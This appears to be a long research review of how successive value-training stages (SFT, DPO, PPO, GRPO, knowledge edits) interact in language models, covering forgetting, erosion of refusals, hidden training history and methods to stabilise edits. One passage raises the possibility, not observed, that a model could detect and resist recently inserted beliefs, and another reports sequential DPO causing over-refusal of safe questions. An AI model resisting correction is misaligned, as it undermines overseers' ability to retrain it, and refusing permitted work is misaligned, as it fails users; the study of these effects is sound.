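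The researchers then applied one of three preference training methods: DPO, SimPO (a variant without a reference model) or PPO (an older reinforcement learning method). On UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, this usually changed stances less than SFT had. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that later preference training rarely changes them, but their results vary by method. After training on UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The PPO and SimPO increases are both larger than the 0.15 increase on immigration after SFT on Alpaca, which they count as evidence that SFT shapes values.

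The data seem to explain why some changes were small. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. So Bhatia and colleagues generated new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the training favoured support for immigration, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalises moving away from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. When DPO training favoured opposition, which the SFT model rarely expressed, the model moved only partway towards it.

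If many HH-RLHF pairs differ mainly in style, the 68.8% fall in the helpfulness margin may partly reflect the loss of a preferred style, and the model's stances on contested questions might hardly have changed.

The study cannot separate the effect of SFT from the effect of coming first, because SFT always came first. SFT can also overwrite earlier training when it comes last. Fu and colleagues found that it undid most of the mathematical gains from reinforcement learning.

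### The longest sequences of value edits

Developers may update a model many times, so tests with only two or three stages are limited. The longest sequences tested so far appear to have between six and nine steps.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference datasets in turn, using SFT and DPO. They class two of the six as value alignment: the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and Safe-RLHF. The others concern helpfulness and general human preferences, instruction following and factual truth. Their measure of forgetting, backward transfer, is the average change in a task's score between the end of its own stage and the end of the sequence:

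backward transfer = average of (final score − score just after training on the task)

The average covers every task except the last, which no later stage can damage. With plain sequential training, backward transfer was −9.2 points when a language model judged the answers. Averaging the judge's scores with two word-overlap metrics, which are poor measures of values, gave −13.4 points.

The study also includes baselines that are missing from Bhandari and colleagues' study. After training on the six tasks in sequence, the model averaged 39.7 on the judge's scale, compared with 54.8 for models trained separately on each task and 57.0 for one trained on all six together. The tasks are therefore compatible, and most of the shortfall comes from learning them in sequence.

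Forgetting explains only about half of the gap between the sequence and the separate models. Adding back what the model forgot gives an average score of about 47.4 just after each stage, which is 7.4 points below the separate models. The model therefore also learned new tasks less well than a fresh copy would have, which a test of retention alone would not show.

The amount of forgetting depended on the task order and the model. CPPO, a version of PPO for learning in sequence, lost 10.2 points on the judge's scale in the main order and 5.6 in reverse. Mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks reduced these losses to 6.7 and 3.4, and the paper's own method, LifeAlign, slightly improved performance on earlier tasks in both orders. On Mistral, another open model, CPPO lost nothing by this measure. These averages combine the value datasets with the other datasets, so they do not show whether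 harmlessness lasted better or worse than, say, instruction following.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, used a longer sequence in which each step stands for a century. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to represent the people of the time. They then trained an assistant on the preferences of each century's model in turn. At each step, they summarised the values of the assistant and of that century's model as 19 numbers each, based on answers to questions about morality and worldviews, and calculated the cosine between the two lists. The total score is the sum of these cosines, so each step adds at most one point.

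Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of updating the assistant. One trained the latest model further, and the other restarted from the original model at every step and trained it only on the current century's preferences. If successive edits gradually damaged the model, restarting should work better.

| Training method | Preferences used at each step | Continue from the latest model | Restart from the original |
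|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Current century | 7.03 | 6.91 |
| DPO | Forecast, simple trend | 6.95 | 6.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | Current century | 3.58 | 4.28 |
| Reinforcement learning | Forecast, simple trend | 0.58 | 6.24 |

The forecasts extend the trend in earlier preferences one century ahead. With DPO, continuing from the latest model was no worse than restarting. Reinforcement learning was much less stable, and some runs on another task damaged the model's ability to follow instructions so badly that the researchers could not finish testing it. But when reinforcement learning used the current century's preferences, continuing did better than restarting on a test of closeness to the values of later centuries, scoring 23.3 against 16.8.

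The DPO result is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because each step is meant to replace the previous century's values and so the test does not measure whether earlier edits last. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and found that their historical models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, so the successive targets may have differed little.

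Data already exist to test a much longer sequence of value edits. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes 49 non-overlapping datasets, each with 4,000 pairs of answers that differ on one value. The researchers trained a separate model on each dataset, so their experiment does not show what would happen if one model were trained on all 49 in turn.

### 250 edits to cultural knowledge

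Researchers have tested far longer sequences of edits to cultural knowledge. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught models that handle images and text to name things they had failed to recognise, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument played at weddings. They edited two sizes of Qwen3-VL and one of Gemma 3, applying up to 250 edits one at a time in five random orders.

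Fine-tuning the last layer corrected a single error almost every time, and so did DPO with the model's wrong answer as the rejected one. When edits were made one after another, every method's performance fell sharply within 50 edits. By 250, last-layer fine-tuning and DPO had both fallen to near zero on the two Qwen models. DPO therefore does not by itself prevent forgetting. Where it has preserved earlier values better, this may be because each stage had thousands of varied examples and spread its changes over many layers.

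After DPO, the smaller Qwen model gave the right name for 56.8% of the latest quarter of edits but only 16.8% of the earliest quarter, a clear sign of forgetting. A fully collapsed model could not score as high as 56.8%, so this comparison probably comes from a shorter sequence. Two versions of WISE, an editor that keeps edited weights alongside the originals, scored between 25% and 32% on both old and new edits. Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that WISE's accumulated edits interfere with one another, since the newest score no better than the oldest.

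Cultural knowledge is only a partial stand-in for values. Each of these edits attaches a name to a kind of object and has one right answer. A model can learn to recognise a nadaswaram without changing its answers about marriage or anything else. Edits to values can reinforce or contradict one another, which rarely happens with edits that teach the names of instruments and dishes. The experiment is more relevant to a developer who plans hundreds of small corrections, each from a single example, than to one who plans a few large rounds of value training.

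### The cost to general ability

Value training can also reduce abilities that no edit targeted. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. DPO on the HH-RLHF harmlessness data lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Bhandari and colleagues used, from 76.9 to 71.4. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell less, from 81.5 to 80.0.

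Most of this loss was avoidable. When Kim and colleagues trained on a selected 5% of the pairs, Llama lost only 0.93 points and Qwen 0.13. Llama also learned harmlessness better, gaining 10.8 points in preference accuracy compared with 8.7 from the full dataset. However, a random 5% reduced Llama's loss to 1.08 points, so most of the improvement came from training on less data. Selection mattered more for Qwen, which lost 0.70 points with random pairs.

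The selection method avoids pairs on which the starting model already has a strong preference, especially for the right answer, and pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. Kim and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by the first risk, the model's existing preference, and trained a separate model on each fifth. Training on the riskiest fifth lowered general ability by 3.48 points and raised preference accuracy by only 1.75, while training on the safest fifth lowered general ability by 0.08 and raised preference accuracy by 3.33. This suggests a danger for sequences that Kim and colleagues did not test. If a developer repeats a value edit that the model has already absorbed, many of the pairs will be of the risky kind, and the model may lose general ability for little benefit.

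Evidence is mixed on which training method most harms general ability. *Thomson* (2026), which describes training with two successive DPO stages, reports that plain SFT could quickly degrade general ability and that DPO tended to be much more robust. But Bhatia and colleagues found no decline on standard tests after SFT. The data and the amount of training probably matter at least as much as the choice between the two methods.

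An average score can also hide losses. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after further training, question by question, in almost 30 combinations of model and training. They counted the questions that a model had answered correctly before training and got wrong afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses:

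forgetting = share that went from right to wrong − (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

Here a and b are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model's score on a four-option test stays at 70% after training, but 10% of its answers change from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Under the formula, three of the ten points lost count as guessing and the other seven as forgetting.

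By this measure, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Performance in mathematics improved substantially, and larger models generally forgot less. Harmon and colleagues conclude that training in sequence does not automatically erode what a model learned in pre-training. This is reassuring about ordinary post-training, but they mostly studied training for instruction following, code and reasoning. They also compared each model with its own starting point and did not track one model through a long series of edits.

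Some of the measured forgetting came from how models presented their answers rather than from lost knowledge. Certain models trained on code gave a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a program. *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (2026) cites other work in which apparent forgetting reflected a change in how a model approached a task. A value edit that changes the style of a model's answers could lower its test scores in the same way, so developers need to read some of the failed answers before concluding that the model has lost an ability.

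## Models that behave alike but respond differently to the next edit

A developer planning another edit needs to know how the model will respond, but current test scores may not show this. The best evidence that training leaves effects these scores miss comes from two experiments in 2026. One varied the opinions a model learned in earlier stages, and the other varied the last text in its pre-training.

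### Eleven mixtures of opinion

The first experiment is the study by Liu and colleagues, in which near-neutral models responded very differently to opposing opinions. Besides Democrats and Republicans, they compared groups defined by education and by religion. For each pair of groups, they built eleven sets of training data, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, all base models that had only been pre-trained.

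The researchers trained each model along five paths. In the main comparison, only the last stage used lopsided data. They measured amplification, the amount by which a model's lean exceeds the lean of its data. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer on 90% of questions, amplification is 20 points. The table averages amplification over the nine combinations of model and pair of groups, using survey questions that had appeared in reworded form in training. The highest possible average is 25 points.

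| Training path | Average amplification (points) | Range over the nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

DPO followed by GRPO amplified the imbalance less than GRPO followed by DPO in eight of the nine combinations. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident in its answers that a later GRPO stage gives it little to learn from. Their measure of confidence supports this. It is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. In models trained on even mixtures throughout, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 after SFT, DPO and then GRPO. Most of these models had agreement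 scores close to 0.5, so a test that records only the chosen answers would not distinguish them.

If this explanation is right, DPO followed by GRPO looks fair mainly because the last stage changes little. GRPO would then also preserve a bias the model had learned in an earlier stage.

Part of the amplification also comes from the scoring. A model that assigns 60% probability to the majority answer on every question will choose that answer every time and appear to agree with the majority completely. When the researchers scored the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all after SFT, but some remained. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and also on questions that the training data had not covered.

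### Removing an earlier preference

Liu and colleagues next tried to undo what a model had learned. They used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama with Democratic agreement scores from 0 to 0.99, then trained each version further on each of the eleven mixtures. In this second round, the SFT mixture that made a version neutral always had between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, however strong the version's earlier lean. DPO on an even mixture left each version's score close to its starting value, and neutralising a strong lean with DPO required a clear majority of opposing answers.

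The DPO formula explains the difference. Suppose answer A is the preferred one in a share q of the training pairs on some question, and answer B in the rest. The average loss is

−q log σ(βh) − (1 − q) log σ(−βh)

which is lowest when σ(βh) = q. Since h is the log of the new odds of A against B divided by the old odds, a fully trained model ends with

new odds = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

With an even mixture, q is 0.5 and the factor is 1, so the odds don't change. SFT has no reference model, and its loss is lowest when the new odds equal q/(1 − q), whatever the old odds were.

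The formula also shows that two models can behave alike but need different preference data to shift them. With β at 0.1, a model that favours B by 99 to 1 reaches even odds when about 61% of the pairs favour A, while a model that favours B by a million to one needs about 80%. Both choose B on a survey question, so their agreement scores are the same. The required percentage depends on the previous stage because the reference is the latest model. If the reference were the original model, the formula would contain the original odds instead.

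GRPO can fail to remove a preference. After SFT on only Republican answers, Llama kept its Republican lean through GRPO on all eleven mixtures, including the one with only Democratic answers. This is probably because Llama almost never produced a Democratic answer for GRPO to reward.

Paths that combined DPO and GRPO preserved the most. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions could not reach neutral on any final mixture. With GRPO followed by DPO, the numbers were three, seven and zero, so neither order is consistently harder to undo. These paths also included an extra stage of training on the original lopsided mixture, so some of the resistance may come from the amount of training rather than the combination of methods.

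### The same lean with different stability

To test stability, Liu and colleagues produced 297 versions of Llama with different training histories. They grouped the versions by their lean after the first stage and after the last, then tried to push each one towards the other party's answers. One intervention halved the weight change from the last stage. Another fine-tuned the model on 40 examples of the other party's answers, taken from questions outside the test. They measured the share of answers on the model's own side that flipped to the other.

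Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages, halving the last update flipped 59% of answers in those that had leaned Republican after the first stage and 1% in those that had leaned Democratic throughout. Simple arithmetic explains much of this gap. If the first stage leaves a score at −1 (Republican) and the last adds 2, halving the last change brings the score to 0. A score that was already +1 after the first stage stays positive however much the last update is shrunk. The result is still good evidence that the weights retain the earlier lean after the later update.

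Fine-tuning is a better test of how a model responds to the next edit, and the gap there was much smaller, at 37% against 26%. But those averages combine different training methods, and separating the methods shows that the one used in the last stage mattered a great deal.

| Last stage | Lean after the first stage | Flipped by halving the last update (%) | Flipped by fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
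| SFT | Republican | 38 | 21 |
| SFT | Democratic | 2 | 12 |
| DPO | Republican | 94 | 63 |
| DPO | Democratic | 1 | 34 |

All of these models ended with a Democratic lean. The figures fit the formula above: SFT largely replaces an earlier preference, while DPO outweighs it and leaves it in place. (No model in this group reached a Democratic lean from a Republican one through GRPO.)

The pattern was stronger after three stages. Fine-tuning then flipped 83% of answers in models that had first leaned Republican and 28% in those that had leaned Democratic throughout. The pattern also appeared in the other two base models. In Qwen, fine-tuning flipped 55% of answers where later stages had changed a clear first lean and 20% where they had preserved it. In OLMo, the corresponding figures were 64% and 26%.

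Prompts produced a different pattern. Telling Llama to disregard the question and give the other party's answer flipped 33% of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 5 to 7% in models that had a clear lean by then, whether or not later training had changed that lean. A model whose answers rarely change under such prompts may therefore still change easily with further training.

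These results call for caution because the groups are broad. Any agreement score above 0.6 counts as a Democratic lean, so models that had changed sides may simply have had weaker leans at the end. The comparison between near-neutral models is also uncertain. The gap of 84% against 26% came after three stages of training. After two stages the difference ran the other way, with 28% of answers flipping in models that had first leaned Republican and 39% in those that had first leaned Democratic, although those groups contained only two and four models. The researchers also pushed each near-neutral model away from the side it slightly favoured, so the direction of the push differed between models.

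A more serious problem is that the models may not have learned opinions in any deep sense. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the measured preference usually reversed too. The models had largely learned which option numbers to favour, and in these surveys the options are often numbered by strength of opinion. The study is therefore strong evidence that models with the same learned habit can respond differently to the next edit because of their past training, but weaker evidence that this is true of values.

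The training reduced some general abilities, but the loss came in the first stage, SFT, and did not grow. Llama's MMLU score was 66.8% before training, 61.7% after SFT and 62.2% after all three stages in either order. Its score on school mathematics fell from 49.7% to 39.8% after SFT and was 40.4% or 41.9% after all three stages, depending on the order. A few other scores rose. The results show no sign of a slow decline, though three stages are too few to rule one out.

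### Six branches that matched before DPO

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for hidden history in refusals, which a habit of choosing option numbers cannot explain. They started with OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion weights, early in its pre-training, after 49 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They made six branches and continued pre-training each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: general web pages, web pages chosen by another filter, discussion of how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts.

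All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, followed by the same DPO on UltraFeedback. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The two were also within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability. DPO then reduced refusals by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch.

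The timing of the safety text mattered too. The researchers trained two more branches on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each branch's refusal rate fell during DPO.

| Test of harmful requests | Web text | Safety text | Filtered web, then safety | Safety, then filtered web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
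| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The same safety text protected refusals when it came last but gave little or no protection when other text followed it. Earlier training can therefore have a lasting effect, though 500 million tokens of unrelated text can largely erase it.

The difference appears with GRPO as well as DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. The training did not reward or punish refusals, so both drops were side effects. The difference also appeared with another arithmetic task, with human preference data and with Pythia, a second family of models, although the two Pythia branches did not start equally matched.

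The cause is still unclear. DPO moved the weights of the two branches by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by changing less. The presence of safety content alone does not explain the protection either. The discussion of AI behaviour contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, yet gave no consistent protection. The synthetic educational text was not about safety but gave partial protection, and after DPO its branch was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch.

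The branches may already have differed in a way that counting refusals could not detect. Suppose two models refuse the same ten requests, but the first favours refusing by a margin of 1 and the second by a margin of 3. An edit that lowers every margin by 2 would eliminate all the refusals in the first model and none in the second. Lu and colleagues counted refusals but did not report how probable each one was, so their experiment does not rule out this explanation. If it is correct, a finer test before DPO could have detected the difference.

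The safety branch also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general tests, a gap already present before DPO. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. A general tendency to refuse survived DPO, with little sign of better judgement about what to refuse. Results on sycophancy and other values changed with the scoring method, so the researchers limit their conclusion to refusals.

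### How quickly history fades

The effect shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of pre-training. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later points in OLMo's training, using 500 million tokens each time. When those tokens equaled about 1% of the earlier training, the safety branch kept 9.1 points more refusal than the web branch (on a version of the tests that includes prompts overlapping with the safety text). At 0.1%, the difference was 3.0 points, but runs varied enough that the true difference could be zero. At 0.0125%, after four trillion tokens of training, the difference was about 0.5 points.

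The last comparison is less informative than it seems, because the later model refused nearly every AdvBench request even after DPO, so there was little loss of refusals to prevent. But reducing the amount of safety text at the original starting point gave a similar result: fifty million tokens had a clear effect, and five million had almost none.

Value edits made after pre-training may not fade as easily. The SFT stage used only 100,000 examples, far less text than pre-training, but taught the models most of their refusals. A small amount of text can have a large effect when it trains a behaviour directly.

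Factual edits show more directly what later training erases. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited up to 10,000 facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as commonsense questions. Across 254 combinations of model, editing method and training, edits generally weakened, but by very different amounts. With 1,000 edits in each case, LoRA training reduced the success rate of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama-2 from 93.2% to 50.5%, while training all the weights of GPT-J reduced the success rate of MEMIT's edits only from 99.1% to 98.7%.

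AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama-2, LoRA training lowered AlphaEdit's score by 35.4 points and MEMIT's by 9.7. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because of how AlphaEdit protects other knowledge. It places edits in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so later training can change those directions without affecting the training loss. A value edit confined to such directions might barely affect the rest of the model and, for the same reason, be easy to erase.

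Fine-tuning changed the models' internal states far more than editing had, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the edits. Edits can therefore disappear even when later training doesn't oppose them.

Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the model's original answer. In one example, the unedited model gave Paris as the place where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, and an edit changed the answer to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. Some edits that had failed also began to work after fine-tuning. The researchers' explanation is that other edits had been suppressing them and fine-tuning removed the conflict. However, several of the edits that began to work had common answers such as "English", which a model might give by default.

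Cheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only the edited layers, or only the other layers, erases more edits than fine-tuning all of them. For 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2, the edit success rates after fine-tuning were 66%, 72% and 98% respectively. But in their main results for the same model, editor and dataset, success after ordinary fine-tuning is 48 to 66%, depending on the method. Compared with those figures, fine-tuning only selected layers erases no more edits than ordinary fine-tuning.

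### Traces of training order

A model's internal states can also preserve the order in which it learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each covering different famous people under invented names. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal states whether a name came from the first stage or the last. The probe was right about 90% of the time on names left out of its training, compared with 50% for guessing.

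The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six datasets mixed together, so the training no longer separated the stages. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. When they instead repeated a single early stage at the end, its names moved to the "most recent" position. Later training can therefore rewrite or blur the record of order without fully removing it.

The signal did not come simply from the size of the internal states or the model's confidence. A model trained in two stages could also learn to use it: after further fine-tuning to report which stage a name came from, it answered correctly for about 80% of new names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could use such information to recognise and resist recently inserted beliefs. They did not find a model doing this, and their data concerned people's birthplaces and occupations, not values.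 The experiment is good evidence that a trace of the training order survives, but it does not show that the trace affects the next edit.

The probe results and the opinion study both indicate that removing a preference from a model's answers is easier than returning the model to the state it would have had without that preference. A second round of SFT can easily bring agreement scores to neutral, and its results were the least sensitive to earlier training. But where the second update had reversed an earlier lean, halving that update still flipped 38% of answers.

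An old preference can also spread through training data. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' agreement scores differed in the same direction as the original models' scores, but only by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average, compared with 62.8 points for the originals. A developer who uses an earlier version of a model to write training data for the next edit could reintroduce a little of what a previous edit removed.

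### Whether each edit makes the next one harder

A long sequence of edits could also reduce a model's plasticity, its ability to learn from further training. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, a study unrelated to the one on opinions, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that successive training stages confine a model's internal states to fewer directions. They measure this with effective rank, which is 1 if the states vary equally in every direction and 0.5 if they vary equally in half of them and not at all in the rest.

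They report results for one model as it went through general, mathematics, code and safety training. Effective rank fell at every stage, from 0.74 to 0.58. After each stage they gave the model a fixed amount of training on a new task, and the score it reached on that task fell from 71.0 to 60.7 across the stages. If accurate, this would be a serious problem that tests of current behaviour miss, because scores on the tasks being taught rose from 54.2 to 70.1.

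The evidence is weak, however. The paper does not identify the model behind these figures or give error bars. It states that the score on the taught tasks improved at every stage, but its own figures show a fall after code training. Its tables on robustness and statistics list the checks and what they would mean, but not the results. Also, the fact that rank and later learning fell together does not establish that one causes the other.

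*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports a milder effect in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, fine-tuned on mathematics, then code, then general questions, for 20 passes each. Later tasks became slightly harder to learn, but the loss of plasticity was limited. The model was small and there were only three tasks, so the result is better evidence about short sequences than long ones.

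Much longer training can do more damage. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that GPT-style models with more than 100 million weights can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new text. Larger models kept that ability for longer, but the paper tentatively concludes that size only delays the loss. The loss also appeared when the mixture of training text stayed the same, so switching between tasks cannot be the only cause. These results come from pre-training, which uses far more text than a few rounds of value training.

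Plasticity also depends on choices made before any value edit. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each step of pre-training, and then fine-tuned the resulting models on twelve tasks, including safety alignment. Within some range, stronger weight decay made models worse at predicting text after pre-training but better at the tasks after fine-tuning. A developer who chose between those models by their pre-training scores would have picked the one that gained less from fine-tuning.

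## Keeping a sequence of value edits stable, and testing that it is

Developers can protect earlier value edits by keeping old data in the training mix, by limiting how far each new edit moves the model, or by retraining the base model on all the data collected so far. Each method has a drawback. To tell whether any of these methods works over a long sequence of edits, developers need a better test than most studies have used.

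### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes material from earlier stages into the training for the new one. In the simplest version, the model trains again on stored preference pairs. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes another version, which penalises changes in the model's next-word probabilities on old data, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the paper's experiments, this penalty led to the least forgetting, and ordinary training on replayed text did almost as well.

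Text generated by the model itself could replace the real data, which would help a developer who no longer has the old datasets. For value edits, the developer should generate this text straight after the edit it is meant to protect, because samples from a later model would reflect any loss of that edit's effects since then.

Replay also protects only what the stored examples cover. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that replays more when the model's loss on stored text rises above the original model's loss, so it responds only to forgetting that raises that loss. The method still reduced forgetting substantially when the stored text imperfectly represented the abilities of interest, but the loss on stored refusals could easily fail to rise when honesty declines.

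In value training, the evidence for replay is mixed. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on six preference datasets in turn, adding stored examples raised the average final score from 39.7 to 49.1. The true gain may be only half as large, because the six scores they list for plain sequential training average 44.5, not 39.7. Using 44.5 would also mean that forgetting explains about three quarters of the gap between sequential and separate training, instead of half. A better average can also hide losses on particular values. Replay raised the final score on Safe-RLHF from 43.1 to 47.0, but lowered the scores on HH-RLHF harmlessness from 50.2 to 47.9 and helpfulness from 34.6 to 31.8.

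### LifeAlign

LifeAlign, the method that Li and colleagues propose, combines replay with two other protections. After each task, it puts a random 20% of the training data into a store of fixed size and mixes the store into the next task. It also changes the DPO loss to

loss = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

where r is the preference margin. The squared factor reduces the training pressure on pairs that the model already gets right. Differentiating the loss shows by how much. Compared with DPO, the pressure is about 122% at a margin of −2, 60% at 0 and 4% at 2.

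This works only if the margin uses an early model as its reference. Li and colleagues describe their reference as the unadapted model. If a developer used the latest model instead, every pair would start the stage with a margin of zero, and the loss couldn't distinguish preferences the model had already learned from new ones.

The other protection acts after training. LifeAlign takes the stage's change to the LoRA matrices and keeps only its strongest directions, enough to account for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. It then halves the part that lies along earlier edits' changes, leaves the part at right angles to them unchanged, and adds the result to the model. For example, if the only earlier change was along (1, 0), a new change of (0.6, 0.8) would become (0.3, 0.8).

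The table uses the judge's scores to show what each addition contributed. Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score after its own stage.

| Version | Average final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Replay without either addition | 49.1 | −7.0 |
| With the changed loss | 51.8 | −4.5 |
| With the adjustment after training | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| With both (LifeAlign) | 57.4 | +1.3 |

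Joint training on all six tasks scored 57.0, so LifeAlign removed essentially all of the drop in score from training in sequence. It also outscored joint training on both value datasets, 54.4 to 50.2 on HH-RLHF harmlessness and 64.7 to 60.1 on Safe-RLHF.

LifeAlign's advantage over plain replay depends on the model. Its final score was 8.3 points higher on Qwen2.5, 3.5 points higher on Llama-3.1 and only 0.7 points higher on Mistral, where scores on earlier tasks still fell by an average of 1.7 points.

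It is also unclear why the adjustment works. As Störk's formula shows, a change at right angles to an earlier edit can still damage that edit. Halving the overlap also weakens a new edit equally whether it agrees or conflicts with an old one. The results are good evidence that LifeAlign helped in these sequences, but weaker evidence that it would help over dozens of edits. A developer would also have to store one set of weight changes for every past edit, along with old examples, which can raise privacy problems.

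### Adding earlier preferences to the loss

Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, protect earlier preferences inside the DPO loss itself. Take a pair of answers from the second stage. Let φ₁ be the amount by which the first stage raised the log-odds of the answer that the second stage prefers, and φ₂ the amount by which the second stage has raised them so far. The loss is

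−log σ(βφ₂ − αβφ₁)

where α sets the importance of the first stage. With α at zero, this is ordinary sequential DPO. Otherwise, training pushes harder on pairs where the two stages agree and more gently where they conflict. For example, with β at 0.1 and a strong earlier preference (φ₁ of 20 or −20), the initial push is 0.55 or 0.45 when α is 0.1, and 0.80 or 0.20 when α is 0.7. DPO's initial push is always 0.5.

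Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 (7 billion weights) on helpfulness and then harmlessness. They altered the data to include harmless but unhelpful refusals so that the two objectives would conflict. The table shows how separate reward models scored the final model's answers.

| α | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 6.53 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
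| 0.7 | 7.13 | −1.42 |

A small α recovered most of the helpfulness with a moderate loss of harmlessness, and raising α further brought little benefit. The method also prevented severe over-refusal. After one pass through the harmlessness data, a model trained with ordinary sequential DPO refused 62.5% of 200 safe questions. A model trained with the constraint refused none, even after five passes.

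In a longer test, four successive stages each trained the model to include a different marker in its answers. After ordinary sequential DPO, the last marker appeared in 99.7% of answers, but the first three appeared in only 10.7%, 1.3% and 0% of answers. With the constraint, each marker appeared in 65 to 98% of answers, and about half the answers contained all four.

These experiments suit the method well because the stages share the same prompts and answers. The loss compares old and new preferences only on the current stage's data, so if the second dataset contained no requests for dangerous information, the loss would not directly preserve how the model responds to them. Sharing the data also saves computation, since developers can store each model's probabilities and reuse them. With new data at every stage, they would have to keep every earlier model and run it on the new answers.

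### Small steps that add up

The distance penalty usually uses the latest model as its reference, so each edit can stay within its limit while the total change keeps growing.

Suppose each of 20 edits moves the model by 0.1. If they all point in the same direction, the model ends up 2.0 from where it started. If they are all at right angles, it ends up 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45, away. More generally, if every pair of edits has the same cosine c, the total distance is

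0.1 × √(20 + 380c)

A cosine of 0.1 between edits raises the distance from 0.45 to 0.76. After 200 edits, the same cosine gives a distance of 6.5, compared with 1.4 for edits at right angles. A slight but consistent overlap in direction can therefore matter more than the size of each edit.

KL divergence, the usual penalty, grows even faster. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1, it equals half the squared distance between their centres. A single step of 0.1 produces a divergence of only 0.005, but 20 such steps in the same direction produce a divergence of 2.0 from the start, 400 times as much.

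Drift can also come from an unintended slant in the data. Suppose that in each of 20 DPO stages, 51% of the pairs on some question favour answer A over answer B, and β is 0.1. By the formula for fully trained DPO, each stage makes the odds of A (0.51/0.49)¹⁰, or about 1.5, times what they are under the reference model. After all 20 stages, the odds of A are about 3,000 times their original value if each stage uses the latest model as its reference, but only 1.5 times if every stage uses the original model.

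If every stage is anchored to the original model, the edits must share one limit on total distance from it. A limit of 0.5 leaves room for 25 edits of length 0.1 at right angles to one another, but only five in the same direction. A penalty for moving away from the original can also pull the model back towards the values that earlier edits replaced. A developer might therefore use the latest model as the training reference, to protect recent edits, and separately limit the total distance from the original.

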